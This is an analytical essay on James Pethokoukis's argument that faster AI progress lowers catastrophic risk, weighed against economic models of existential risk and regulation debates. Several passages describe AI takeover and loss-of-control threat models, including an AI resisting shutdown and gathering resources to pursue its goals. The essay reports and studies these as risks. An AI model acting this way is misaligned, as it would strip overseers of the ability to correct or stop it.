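# James Pethokoukis's "Up Wing" conservative futurism and his case for faster AI

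## The Up Wing idea and what Pethokoukis expects from AI

James Pethokoukis is an American economics writer and a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington. He covered the stock market and economic policy for Investor's Business Daily, US News & World Report and Reuters, joined AEI in 2011, and now writes a newsletter called *Faster, Please!*. In his book *The Conservative Futurist* (2023), he argues that Americans gave up a much richer future in the early 1970s, when they cut back on science and made it hard to build things. He sees artificial intelligence as the best chance in half a century to get that future back, so he wants AI to advance quickly and thinks pauses and government permits for new models would do more harm than good.

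### Up Wing and Down Wing

Pethokoukis thinks the old dispute between left and right obscures a more important one about risk and the future. The Daily Economy's *Building the Future the Past Promised* quotes his book's definition of Up Wing as "solution-oriented future optimism", the belief that fast growth and new technology can solve big problems and give people more prosperity and opportunity. Down Wing "is about accepting limits, even yearning for them". Down Wingers avoid risk, especially from innovation, until they understand the possible threats to daily life and the environment. Pethokoukis applies the labels to people, decades and films. He considers *Star Trek* Up Wing, unlike most of what Hollywood makes today.

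Pethokoukis borrowed the terms from F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist later known as FM-2030, who published *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* in 1973. Esfandiary considered left and right obsolete, according to the Washington Examiner's *The optimistic conservative's guide to the future*. He was also a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to carry people past the limits of human biology. Pethokoukis told the policy writer Brink Lindsey in *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis* (2024) that he is not a transhumanist, but he kept Esfandiary's division between Up Wing and Down Wing. His main historical example of that division is the fight over nuclear power. He told Lindsey that ChatGPT split people the same way almost at once, with some relieved that stagnation might end and others afraid first for their jobs and then for their lives.

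The precautionary principle is the formal version of the Down Wing outlook. Pethokoukis defines it as the rule that significant activities "should not proceed until threats of damage are fully understood". He contrasts it with a "proactionary principle", under which people treat uncertainty as an opportunity and deal with the harms of a new technology directly. The Dispatch's *Standing Beside History, Yelling ‘Go!’* quotes the book's shortest statement of the idea: "The burden of proof is on the defender of stasis."

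This rule matters most when evidence is thin. Precaution makes a developer wait until it can show that a product is safe, while Pethokoukis's rule lets the product through unless a regulator can show that it is harmful. Two people who agree on all the known facts about an AI model can therefore reach opposite decisions. Allowing products by default works well when harms show up early and people can undo them, which was true of most of the technologies in his book. It is much less clear that the worst harms from AI would show up early or be reversible.

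### The Great Downshift

For about two decades after the Second World War, US productivity (output per hour of work) grew fast, and in the 1960s officials, chief executives and economists mostly expected that growth to continue. Pethokoukis dates the end of that period to 1973. Productivity growth has been weaker since, except for a burst in the late 1990s and early 2000s. He calls this the Great Downshift, an idea that closely resembles the economist Tyler Cowen's "Great Stagnation".

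In The Ezra Klein Show's *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast* (2024), Pethokoukis said that if the earlier pace of growth had continued, the $25 trillion economy could be two or three times as big, and the median family might earn $150,000 instead of $80,000. Growth would have to be about 1.4 percentage points a year higher for fifty years to make the economy twice as big, and about 2.2 points higher to make it three times as big.

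Pethokoukis blames several causes. By the 1970s industry had drawn the big gains from electricity and the internal combustion engine, and no comparable wave of inventions followed. Research became harder and more expensive. Washington also let research spending fall as a share of the economy after it won the race to the moon, and Congress passed environmental laws, above all the National Environmental Policy Act, whose cost to builders hardly anyone foresaw. He blames cultural changes too, telling Lindsey that the environmental movement overcorrected, that Vietnam and Watergate destroyed trust in large institutions, and that film-makers stopped imagining futures anyone would want to live in.

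Klein, a liberal who shares much of the diagnosis, asked why, if American policy mistakes did the damage, no other rich country avoided them and raced ahead. France built far more nuclear power and still does not have very cheap energy. Pethokoukis answered that the slowdown hit everyone because ideas had become harder to find everywhere, and that national decisions then made things better or worse. That is a sensible answer, but it means better policy would have achieved less than his figure suggests. An economy "two or three times as big" is what the old pace of growth would have delivered, and if part of the slowdown was going to happen anyway, better policy could have delivered only some of that gain.

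The claim that the ideas ran out is also in some doubt. In May 2025 Pethokoukis wrote about a Census Bureau working paper on this. According to Personal Learnings' *Faster, Please!*, an online archive that summarises the newsletter issue by issue, the paper found that patents per research dollar had gone up, but that since about 2000 firms had become much worse at turning inventions into growth. If so, the problem lies more in how companies use inventions than in research.

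To address these causes, Pethokoukis would double government research spending, change the permitting laws, allow denser cities and admit more immigrants. To change the culture, he proposes optimistic science fiction, new world's fairs and a "Genesis Clock" that would count down to a better age as the Doomsday Clock counts down to catastrophe. When Klein remarked that he seemed confident more research money would bring more results, Pethokoukis said he was, "at least on even days". Klein then pointed out that SpaceX had advanced rocketry on less money than NASA. Pethokoukis replied that SpaceX had built on earlier work, but admitted that he would not know whether more spending paid off until the country tried it.

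Klein's best objection was political. Pethokoukis believes that fast growth makes people bolder, and he cites the light regulation of the internet during the 1990s boom. But the cautious 1970s came straight after the longest boom of the century, and Pethokoukis says that people care more about clean air and safety as they grow richer. Pethokoukis replied that fifty years of stagnation should have taught Americans that avoiding risk was the riskiest choice. He hopes voters will learn that lesson, but an AI boom could just as well end the way the postwar boom did, with a rich and nervous public that votes for restraint.

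### Why AI matters to the programme

Pethokoukis began the book in 2020 as a lament titled *Lost Future*. Fast vaccines, reusable rockets and, in November 2022, ChatGPT followed, and he told Lindsey that AI in particular gave the book its purpose. AI looked like a new general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries at once as electricity did, after decades with too few of them.

The formula in his February 2025 essay "The Formula for the Future", as Personal Learnings summarises it, combines information-processing power, abundant energy and what he calls entrepreneurial techno-capitalism. Better AI helps engineers design better power sources, cheap power runs more AI, and entrepreneurs who can profit from both keep investing. Slow permits and precautionary rules interrupt this cycle. His example was Stargate, the giant American data-centre project.

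In *The Up Wing combo of AI and energy* (2025), Pethokoukis used two economic models to explain the mechanism. Ping Wang and Tsz-Nga Wong treat AI as a technology that learns from the people who use it until it can replace many of them. In their model, this eliminates 23 percent of existing jobs in the long run and raises productivity by 366 percent. It does not cause mass unemployment, because people working with AI become so productive that firms would rather hire them than replace them. Derek Lemoine's model deals with energy. Relying on wood and muscle kept people poor because land limited the supply of both, and coal lifted that limit. Solar power could go further than coal if solar-powered robots made more panels and more robots, provided each panel produced enough energy over its life to make up for what it took to make it. Pethokoukis thinks the same logic would hold for nuclear,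 geothermal and fusion power.

Both models describe conditions under which growth would feed on itself, but neither is a forecast. Lemoine's loop also needs machines that can build machines with almost no human labour, which even a very clever chatbot does not provide. Pethokoukis reads the Wang and Wong result as applying to powerful AI that falls short of full human ability. Once AI reaches that level, firms may no longer have a reason to prefer the human partner, so the reassurance about jobs does not apply to the systems that AI companies say they are trying to build.

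His estimates of how much AI could raise growth vary. On Klein's podcast he imagined an AI "80% as efficient as a human" and said the economy could then grow "a point and a half faster" for a long time. After fifty years, that would make the economy about twice as large as it would otherwise be, a gain roughly equal to what he thinks the Downshift cost. In November 2024, according to Personal Learnings, he put potential US growth at about 1.8 percent a year and treated AI as the wildcard that might bring it back to 3 percent. Two months later, in "A (new) American Golden Age", he wrote that AI might double or triple baseline growth, which would mean 3.6 to 5.4 percent a year if the baseline is 1.8 percent.

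History gives some reason to prefer the lower figures. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI* (2026) discusses work by the economist Chad Jones, who shows that average US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. That long-run average hardly changed with the arrival of electric light, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. Perhaps general-purpose technologies sustain growth but do not speed it up. AI could still be an exception, since it can help with research.

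Pethokoukis also hopes that growth will ease the national debt. The "Golden Age" essay has half a point of extra productivity growth cutting projected federal debt in 2054 from 166 to 124 percent of GDP. That is a large improvement, though it would still leave the debt bigger, relative to the economy, than it is now. Others have since run similar sums:

| Source | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
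| Pethokoukis, January 2025 | 0.5 points more productivity growth a year | Debt of 124% of GDP in 2054, not 166% |
| Economists' model, May 2026 | Productivity growth of 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade | Deficit of 3.7% of GDP in 2035, not 6.2%; debt roughly stable |
| Mehrotra and Overcash, July 2026 | A once-in-a-generation productivity shock | Deficit about 5 points of GDP lower by 2036, before offsets that could take back over half |

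The May 2026 model from Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) assumes that displaced workers move smoothly into new jobs. Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, drop that kind of assumption and consider how AI could strain the budget. People may live longer and draw more benefits. Income may shift from wages to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. Interest rates may rise, and an AI arms race may increase defence spending. They conclude that AI is unlikely to close the fiscal gap even in optimistic scenarios.

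Pethokoukis often cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, while consumers get the rest. That estimate describes past innovations. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* reports that economists forecast little difference in unemployment between slow and rapid AI progress, which fits his view. But the same economists expect labour's share of national income to fall several percentage points further by 2030 if progress is rapid. People could gain a great deal as consumers of cheap AI services while receiving a smaller share of national income as workers.

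### How soon

Pethokoukis, whose newsletter is called *Faster, Please!*, is cautious about claiming results from AI so far. In *America's new Golden Age* (2025), published weeks after the "Golden Age" essay, he told readers that the age of AI "isn't yet here". Later that month, in *The Age of AI* (2025), he wrote that AI fits a familiar historical pattern in which transformative technologies take time to raise productivity.

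In *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (2026), Pethokoukis describes an "Acela Corridor Consensus" (ACC), named after the fast train between Washington and Boston. Its members are mostly economists at big banks, government institutions and think tanks. They see generative AI as an important general-purpose technology, the next stage of the computer revolution, but find no strong evidence of a sudden break in history. Those in the "San Francisco Consensus" expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, fairly soon, "for good or ill". Pethokoukis says he works inside the ACC "both geographically and intellectually", and for that reason keeps looking for evidence that it is too cautious.

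His AEI posts from autumn 2026 stay close to the ACC line. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* (2026), he wrote that AI might well have a major economic effect beyond the investment boom, but that patience "continues to be required". Two months later, he ended *AI at the Ground-Level for Business* (2026) by predicting that established firms will eventually learn to use AI well and new firms will build around it from the start, and repeated that "patience is still required". *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* (2026), published between the two, called this stage a persistent theme in the economic history of progress.

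Pethokoukis wrote in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution* (2026) that AI was playing little or no part in the recent rise in US productivity growth, but that he expected this to change. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), supports the first claim. They judge that the rise probably reflects causes older than generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, which is a while ago in this field. They also think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

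Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, explain why a powerful technology might have little visible effect at first. Before a firm gains anything from AI, it has to train its staff and reorganise its work. That takes people and money away from making goods, so measured productivity dips, and it rises only as the new methods take hold. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Since late 2022 AI investment has surged while growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, has stayed near its historical average, which fits the early part of the curve.

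It also fits less hopeful accounts, because at the bottom of the curve a coming boom can't be distinguished from a permanent letdown. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided, and that its gains will therefore fall short even of those in the late 1990s, when output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year.

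In *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (2026), Pethokoukis also cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the public. About 80 percent of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look a lot like the world of 2026. The AI experts' agreement with the other groups is striking. Still, the survey records what people expected in the spring of 2026, and about a fifth of each group did not share the majority view. A majority of that size is enough to rely on for a business plan, but not for a question about catastrophe.

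The best-known work on the other side is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which is led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, a race between the United States and China produces superintelligence. In one ending, the system kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, a small American committee controls it and life becomes "unimaginably amazing". Pethokoukis discussed the sequel, AI 2040, in *Superintelligence soon* (2026). Adapting a courtroom rule about lying witnesses, he suggested that one plainly absurd premise can discredit a whole scenario. He saw the problem in the economics, "even if you buy the technological argument".

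That concession matters more than he allows, because a scenario can be wrong about how quickly GDP would grow and still be right about what the machines could do. Bad economics is a fair reason to distrust policies that depend on it, but it gives little reason to doubt a forecast of capability.

### Slow adoption and dangerous models

Although their productivity findings sound undramatic, Carollo and colleagues describe a technology that is advancing very fast. They cite the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics, and an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. New models also complete increasingly long software tasks. This progress came while most American firms were barely using AI.

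In May 2026, according to Personal Learnings, Pethokoukis was responding to a scare over the hacking ability of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The scare had pushed even a White House friendly to the industry towards an approval system for the most capable models. AI's effect on productivity at that time was close to zero. This is consistent with a model being useful to hackers, because productivity statistics average over the whole economy. An insurance company has to rewrite its procedures, satisfy its lawyers and retrain its staff before a better model affects its output, but an attacker who wants help breaking into a hospital's network doesn't have to do any of that.

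The San Francisco forecast relies mainly on AI speeding up AI research, so it does not depend on ordinary firms adopting AI either. Only a handful of laboratories need to adopt it. Carollo and colleagues note that AI coding tools are already accelerating this research. Slow adoption elsewhere could hold the laboratories back if it left them short of revenue, but the same economists report that the companies that make the models have grown extremely fast.

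The figures Pethokoukis follows are good evidence about when growth will arrive but poor evidence about danger. They may not even show which forecast is coming true. Money and Banking argues that employment responds so slowly that the usual indicators would not show central bankers which AI future they were in until long after they had to act.

Slow adoption lowers some risks, because workers get more time to adjust and fewer power grids and hospitals come to depend on systems that nobody fully understands. But it does not limit what the few people who already have the most capable model can do with it. Samuel Hammond, an economist whom Pethokoukis interviewed for the newsletter in October 2025, also distinguished between adoption and frontier development. He would push hard to spread AI through the economy, where he thinks the risk is low, and reserve intensive oversight for the frontier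 laboratories.

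## The argument that faster progress lowers the risk of catastrophe

Pethokoukis goes further than Hammond and argues that speed itself protects people. He made the case in January 2025 in *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! piece that calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk".

The essay starts with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who predicted in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive by the late 2020s, with superintelligence perhaps soon after. Aschenbrenner worries most about cheap new weapons of mass destruction, and thinks an international race through an "intelligence explosion" would be extremely risky. But he had also just written a paper with the economist Philip Trammell, from which Pethokoukis concluded that going faster is often safer in the long run. Pethokoukis compared progress to a ladder with dangerous rungs, where a slow climber spends longer on each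 one. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the danger.

Pethokoukis tied this to an argument from his book. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had written that people who refuse to act until they know how things will turn out "cannot do anything at all". Pethokoukis thinks rich, technologically advanced countries can act without that foresight because they have the money and know-how to solve problems as they come up, assuming adequate government. This applies the Up Wing attitude toward risk to safety policy. He concluded that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all".

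Wildavsky's point, like the rule of allowing new products by default, applies only to mistakes that people can undo. So Pethokoukis's conclusion depends heavily on the economics paper, which deals with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In their simplest model the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Economists call this state risk, because it builds up with the time spent in a given state. To get the total, take the yearly hazard at each level of technology, divide it by the speed at which society passes through that level, and add up the results:

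*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

Here *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) the hazard at that level, *Ȧ* the speed of progress and *X* the cumulative risk. The chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). If technology advances twice as fast, each level adds half as much to *X*.

Acceleration can make the world more dangerous for a while, since hazardous technology arrives sooner. In this model that doesn't matter in the long run, because society would have passed through the same levels of technology anyway and now does so faster. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice, since even a small hazard eventually leads to catastrophe if it never goes away. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help either, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

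I think this argument corrects the common idea that standing still is safe. But it only favours speed if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and fast enough to keep the total hazard over time finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain even if technology arrives a few years sooner.

### Richer societies pay for more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard would fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In their second model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety, whether by banning risky processes or by paying for things like pandemic detection. At first the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Beyond a certain level of wealth, the planner starts giving up consumption and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner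 call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use for pollution that rises as countries industrialise and falls once they are rich.

Faster growth brings the safer period forward. It also gives the planner a reason to be more careful now, because a better future means there is more to lose.

However, faster progress improves the chance of survival only slightly in their own simulation. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today and growth of 2 percent, the hazard peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it would take more than 170 years to halve. These settings are only illustrative. Still, a process in which people gradually grow rich enough to buy safety doesn't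 offer much protection against a technology that might go from useful to uncontrollable within a few years.

### When speed itself adds danger

Transition risk is the danger that comes from making an advance, regardless of how long society then spends at the new level. In slides for a January 2025 economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave the examples of a frontier virology lab and "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact".

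How speed affects transition risk depends on an exponent called ζ (zeta). When ζ is one, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below one and raises it if ζ is above one. A value above one seems plausible for AI if faster progress leaves developers less time to test one model before they build the next.

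Pethokoukis's ten steps show how much this matters. The percentages here are made up for illustration:

| Assumed risk | Ten steps in 20 years | Ten steps in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| State risk of 1% a year | 18% | 5% |
| The same, plus 1% per step at either pace | 26% | 14% |
| The same, plus 1% per step at the slow pace and 3% at the fast pace | 26% | 30% |

His conclusion holds in the top two rows but not in the bottom one. The slower pace becomes safer once the risk per step at the fast pace exceeds about 2.5 percent. If the risk per step rises smoothly with speed between the two values in the bottom row, a schedule between the two paces is safest. It takes about twelve years and carries a total risk of about 24 percent.

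The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) centers on this idea of a safest speed. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster progress makes people both richer and safer until growth reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between wealth and safety. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2PM, 2026), an enthusiastic commentary on a business blog, the safest rate can be finite when danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

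The paper is a strong argument against stopping all technology for good, but it doesn't show whether AI is now moving too slowly or too fast. Although Pethokoukis wrote before the later version came out, the 2024 version already called the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous, and his essay leaves out transition risk.

Good policy can strengthen Pethokoukis's case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a society is making sacrifices for safety, ζ can go well above one before faster progress becomes more dangerous. With the values in their simulation, the limit rises to five. Until those sacrifices begin, the limit is one, and in the simulation they begin only when the hazard peaks. They admit that their model exaggerates this benefit because it lets one safety measure cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but every laboratory has to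 buy its own protective equipment.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that everything affecting the risk of catastrophe speeds up together, but Pethokoukis applies their result to AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may lower risk more than speeding up all research. They also describe a case in which safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. In that case, speeding up technology can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe.

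Pethokoukis could reply that AI is a general-purpose technology and will speed up the defences too. That may well be right for vaccine design or finding software flaws. It is harder to believe for legislatures, courts and treaties, which improve slowly. His argument depends on these institutions because he assumes adequate government.

Their results also depend on tolerable policy. They write that slowing down reduces risk only if there is a policy failure "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. Economists who study races have described such failures. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise concludes that a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't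 stop the race. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter had already objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. That objection seems right to me, and it weakens the case for the Kuznets curve, since more wealth doesn't remove the fear. But it is also a problem for advocates of a slowdown, because rivals who can't agree on safety measures may not agree on a pause either.

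It is less clear whether the hazard will ever fall. According to a forum *Summary* of his critique, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties risk to consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 model does tie risk to technology, and its authors believe it withstands the criticism. Loss of control over AI is a harder case for them, because a society that no longer makes its own decisions cannot choose to spend more on safety.

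Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI laboratories. Gan also accounts for what a laboratory learns during a pause, which Pethokoukis's ladder analogy leaves out. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and researching safety, and what it learns about safety reduces the risk from every later model. A month's pause therefore lowers total risk if what the laboratory learns in that month reduces future risk by more than the risk the current model poses during the month.

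Gan's main scenario covers the 18 months it would take, at full speed, to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. In this scenario, the risk of permanently losing control of AI during that period is 75 percent. If the laboratory first spends a year only on safety, then follows the same path with its spare computing power still devoted to safety, the risk falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than the scenario's central assumption. However, customers would get no service until the thirtieth month.

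If safety research achieves nothing, though, the result supports Pethokoukis's argument. A rule that slows development by limiting the computing power for stronger models then raises the risk by 5.4 points, because dangerous models are around for longer. A pause can also backfire if laboratories stockpile computing power and rush ahead afterwards.

The 75 percent is an estimate from the AI Futures Project, whose members are among the most worried people in the field, rather than a measurement. The model's structure is more useful than its numbers. Whether slowing down helps depends mostly on how much danger a month of safety research removes, and nobody has measured that. Pethokoukis in effect assumes that we would learn nothing useful about safety in the extra fifteen years.

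### How much risk is growth worth?

Other economists ask how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. Pethokoukis's January essay mentions one of them, Chad Jones, in parentheses.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life for an average American is worth about six times their yearly consumption, and the multiple rises with income. Jones shows that society should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

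How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure with a risk-aversion number. When that number is one, wellbeing rises with income without limit, though more and more slowly. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When the number is two, wellbeing from consumption has a ceiling, so society stops after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, the right choice in both cases is never to start it.

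Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society takes all the risk at the moment it adopts the AI. These are the highest extinction risks worth accepting:

| What AI delivers if all goes well | Risk aversion about 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

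For people with a risk aversion of two or three, even infinite wealth hardly changes how much risk of extinction from AI is worth accepting. Longer lives change it a great deal, because the gain and the potential loss are both years of life. Pethokoukis reports this exception fairly, and it is the best economic reason to accept a large risk from AI.

It is a much weaker reason to hurry. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, each year of delay results in extra deaths equal to about 0.5 percent of the population. Counting only those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Jones does not model that choice, but says it may be best to delay using AI until safety work has lowered the risk.

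The two papers Pethokoukis cites are also in tension. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Kuznets model, humanity has a chance of long-run survival only if risk aversion is above one. Rich people buy safety because more consumption no longer means much to them, which also makes it a poor reason to risk extinction. Their simulation sets risk aversion at 1.5, and at that value Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 10 percent for fast growth without longer lives.

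Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious. Here p(doom) is the probability that AI causes human extinction. They assume that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people will permanently take over decision-making, partly because firms that keep slower humans in charge will lose to firms that don't. They compare a future in which the AI's goals match human flourishing with several in which they don't. Under realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer never to build such AI. That changes only if wellbeing can rise without limit, and even then the planner would give up a great deal to reduce the danger.

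Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, reported the most striking figures from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the acceptable risk of extinction at less than one in 100,000, and finds that even a society much less worried about risk would give up over 90 percent of its consumption to prevent extinction. Its abstract called current safety efforts "vastly insufficient" in March 2025, but only "insufficient" after a revision in April 2026.

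### Pethokoukis's replies

Pethokoukis rightly objects that these conclusions depend on assumptions about risk and the value of the future that nobody can prove. With a risk aversion of two, Jones would accept nearly a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, thousands of times more than Growiec and Prettner's limit. But this disagreement matters less if the danger is large. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, have put p(doom) at around 10 to 25 percent. At a risk aversion of two or more, Jones would reject a risk that large unless AI also made lives much longer.

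His second objection is that the paper is too dismissive of dangers we already face, such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, which advanced AI might help with. This repeats the state-risk argument. His own newsletter quotes two estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at about 17 percent, with AI responsible for about 10 points of that, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put it at 9 percent, with AI responsible for about 8. On either estimate, an AI that removed every other danger would still add more risk than it took away. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is well under 1 percent would reach the opposite conclusion, so the objection works only for people who already think AI is fairly safe.

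Pethokoukis also doubts that anyone will stop AI or spend trillions on safety, and thinks the paper's practical use is to support spending "some increased amount" on safety research. He says a federal moonshot on AI safety might be warranted, and would otherwise "proceed carefully" and adjust along the way. This is more moderate than the January essay. In the same issue, he describes a later paper in which Jones recommends spending far more, at least 1 percent of economic output a year, or about $250 billion in a $25 trillion economy. If safety research works, a programme of that size would help Pethokoukis's case more than any argument about ladders, because it would make fast progress less dangerous.

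Pethokoukis's deeper criticism is that safety researchers too often treat AI as if it had human-like drives. He draws on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that AI is not alive, has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster does.

There is no reason to assume that software has the drive to survive that evolution gave animals, but the argument for danger doesn't depend on it. Growiec and Prettner write that a takeover requires only a conflict between what the AI is optimising for and what people want, not "consciousness" or "hostility". A chess program will take your queen without any desire to win. An AI pursuing almost any long-term objective has a practical reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve that objective. Whether real systems will behave this way depends on how companies train them, not on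 whether they are alive. Andreessen also describes AI as "controlled by people", which is the point in dispute.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also distance themselves from Andreessen. They say that their paper does not argue against regulating risky technologies, and that their work does not support Andreessen's view if he is read as opposing large sacrifices for safety. Even if Andreessen were right that AI will never have goals, a person could still use it to build a weapon, which is the danger that worried Aschenbrenner most.

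## Rules for AI, warnings of doom and the race with China

The scare over Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 led Pethokoukis to spell out what government should do about dangerous models. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), he wrote that Vice President JD Vance had summoned the heads of the AI companies to discuss the exposure of small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities. Pethokoukis thought it hardly mattered for policy whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's hacking ability, because Mythos had already changed the politics. He responded "Yikes" to the idea of an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's).

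### A report card instead of a permission slip

Under pre-release approval, a company would submit a finished model for testing and wait for the government's permission to release it. An AEI article, which also opposes the idea, compares it to drug approval, where independent testers check a product's safety under government supervision.

Pethokoukis would let companies release models without permission. According to Personal Learnings, he would instead require them to publish their safety practices and have outsiders verify them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) rests on a similar principle, "trust but verify". A bad report would presumably lead customers, insurers and investors to pressure the company, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

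Pethokoukis thinks existing law already covers most of what AI does. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the emails. In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (2025), he asked for rules on specific harms, such as fraud and discrimination, rather than limits on how companies train models. He also wanted faster permits for data centres and reactors, and federal rules that override the states'. His precedent is the internet of the 1990s, which Washington mostly left to older laws and agencies.

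He also fears that approval would protect the biggest companies. In *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, he takes up a warning from the law professor Eric Goldman. Complying with AI rules costs a lot, so smaller firms drop out. The few large companies that remain are powerful enough to worry regulators, who then write more rules and drive out more competitors. The public also loses benefits that nobody can list in advance. Regulators in the mid-1990s could not have predicted what people would do with the internet, and Goldman thinks rules based on their guesses would have prevented much of it.

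Encode quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who adds that approval would create "a false sense of security" because laboratory tests reveal only so much about a technology that people will use in many different settings. That is true, but a report card would have the same problem if its reviewers relied on the same tests.

Within weeks, the government was restricting models even though no law required their approval. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew them within ninety minutes of hearing from officials. Pethokoukis wrote in *FP! Week In Review #37* that the bet on light regulation "now looks shaky" and that an "FDA for AI" no longer seemed far-fetched. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The policy writer Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's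 *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Ball explained that delay is expensive because laboratories recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and each lost week shortens that period.

Third Way, a centrist think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argues that the government already has a veto, so Congress should replace it with independent checks and a process the public can understand. Pethokoukis's objections apply most strongly to the improvised veto. A law with published tests and deadlines would still slow releases, but companies would know what they had to pass.

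### The case his own guests made

Pethokoukis regularly interviews people who disagree with him. Three of them give good answers to his arguments for light regulation, in interviews that Personal Learnings summarises.

James Miller, a free-market economist at Smith College, puts the chance of AI doom above 90 percent. He treats extinction as an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction. That means 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, but only about 100 of them would be among the company's 10,000 staff and shareholders. Competition makes this worse, since a company that holds back loses business to rivals.

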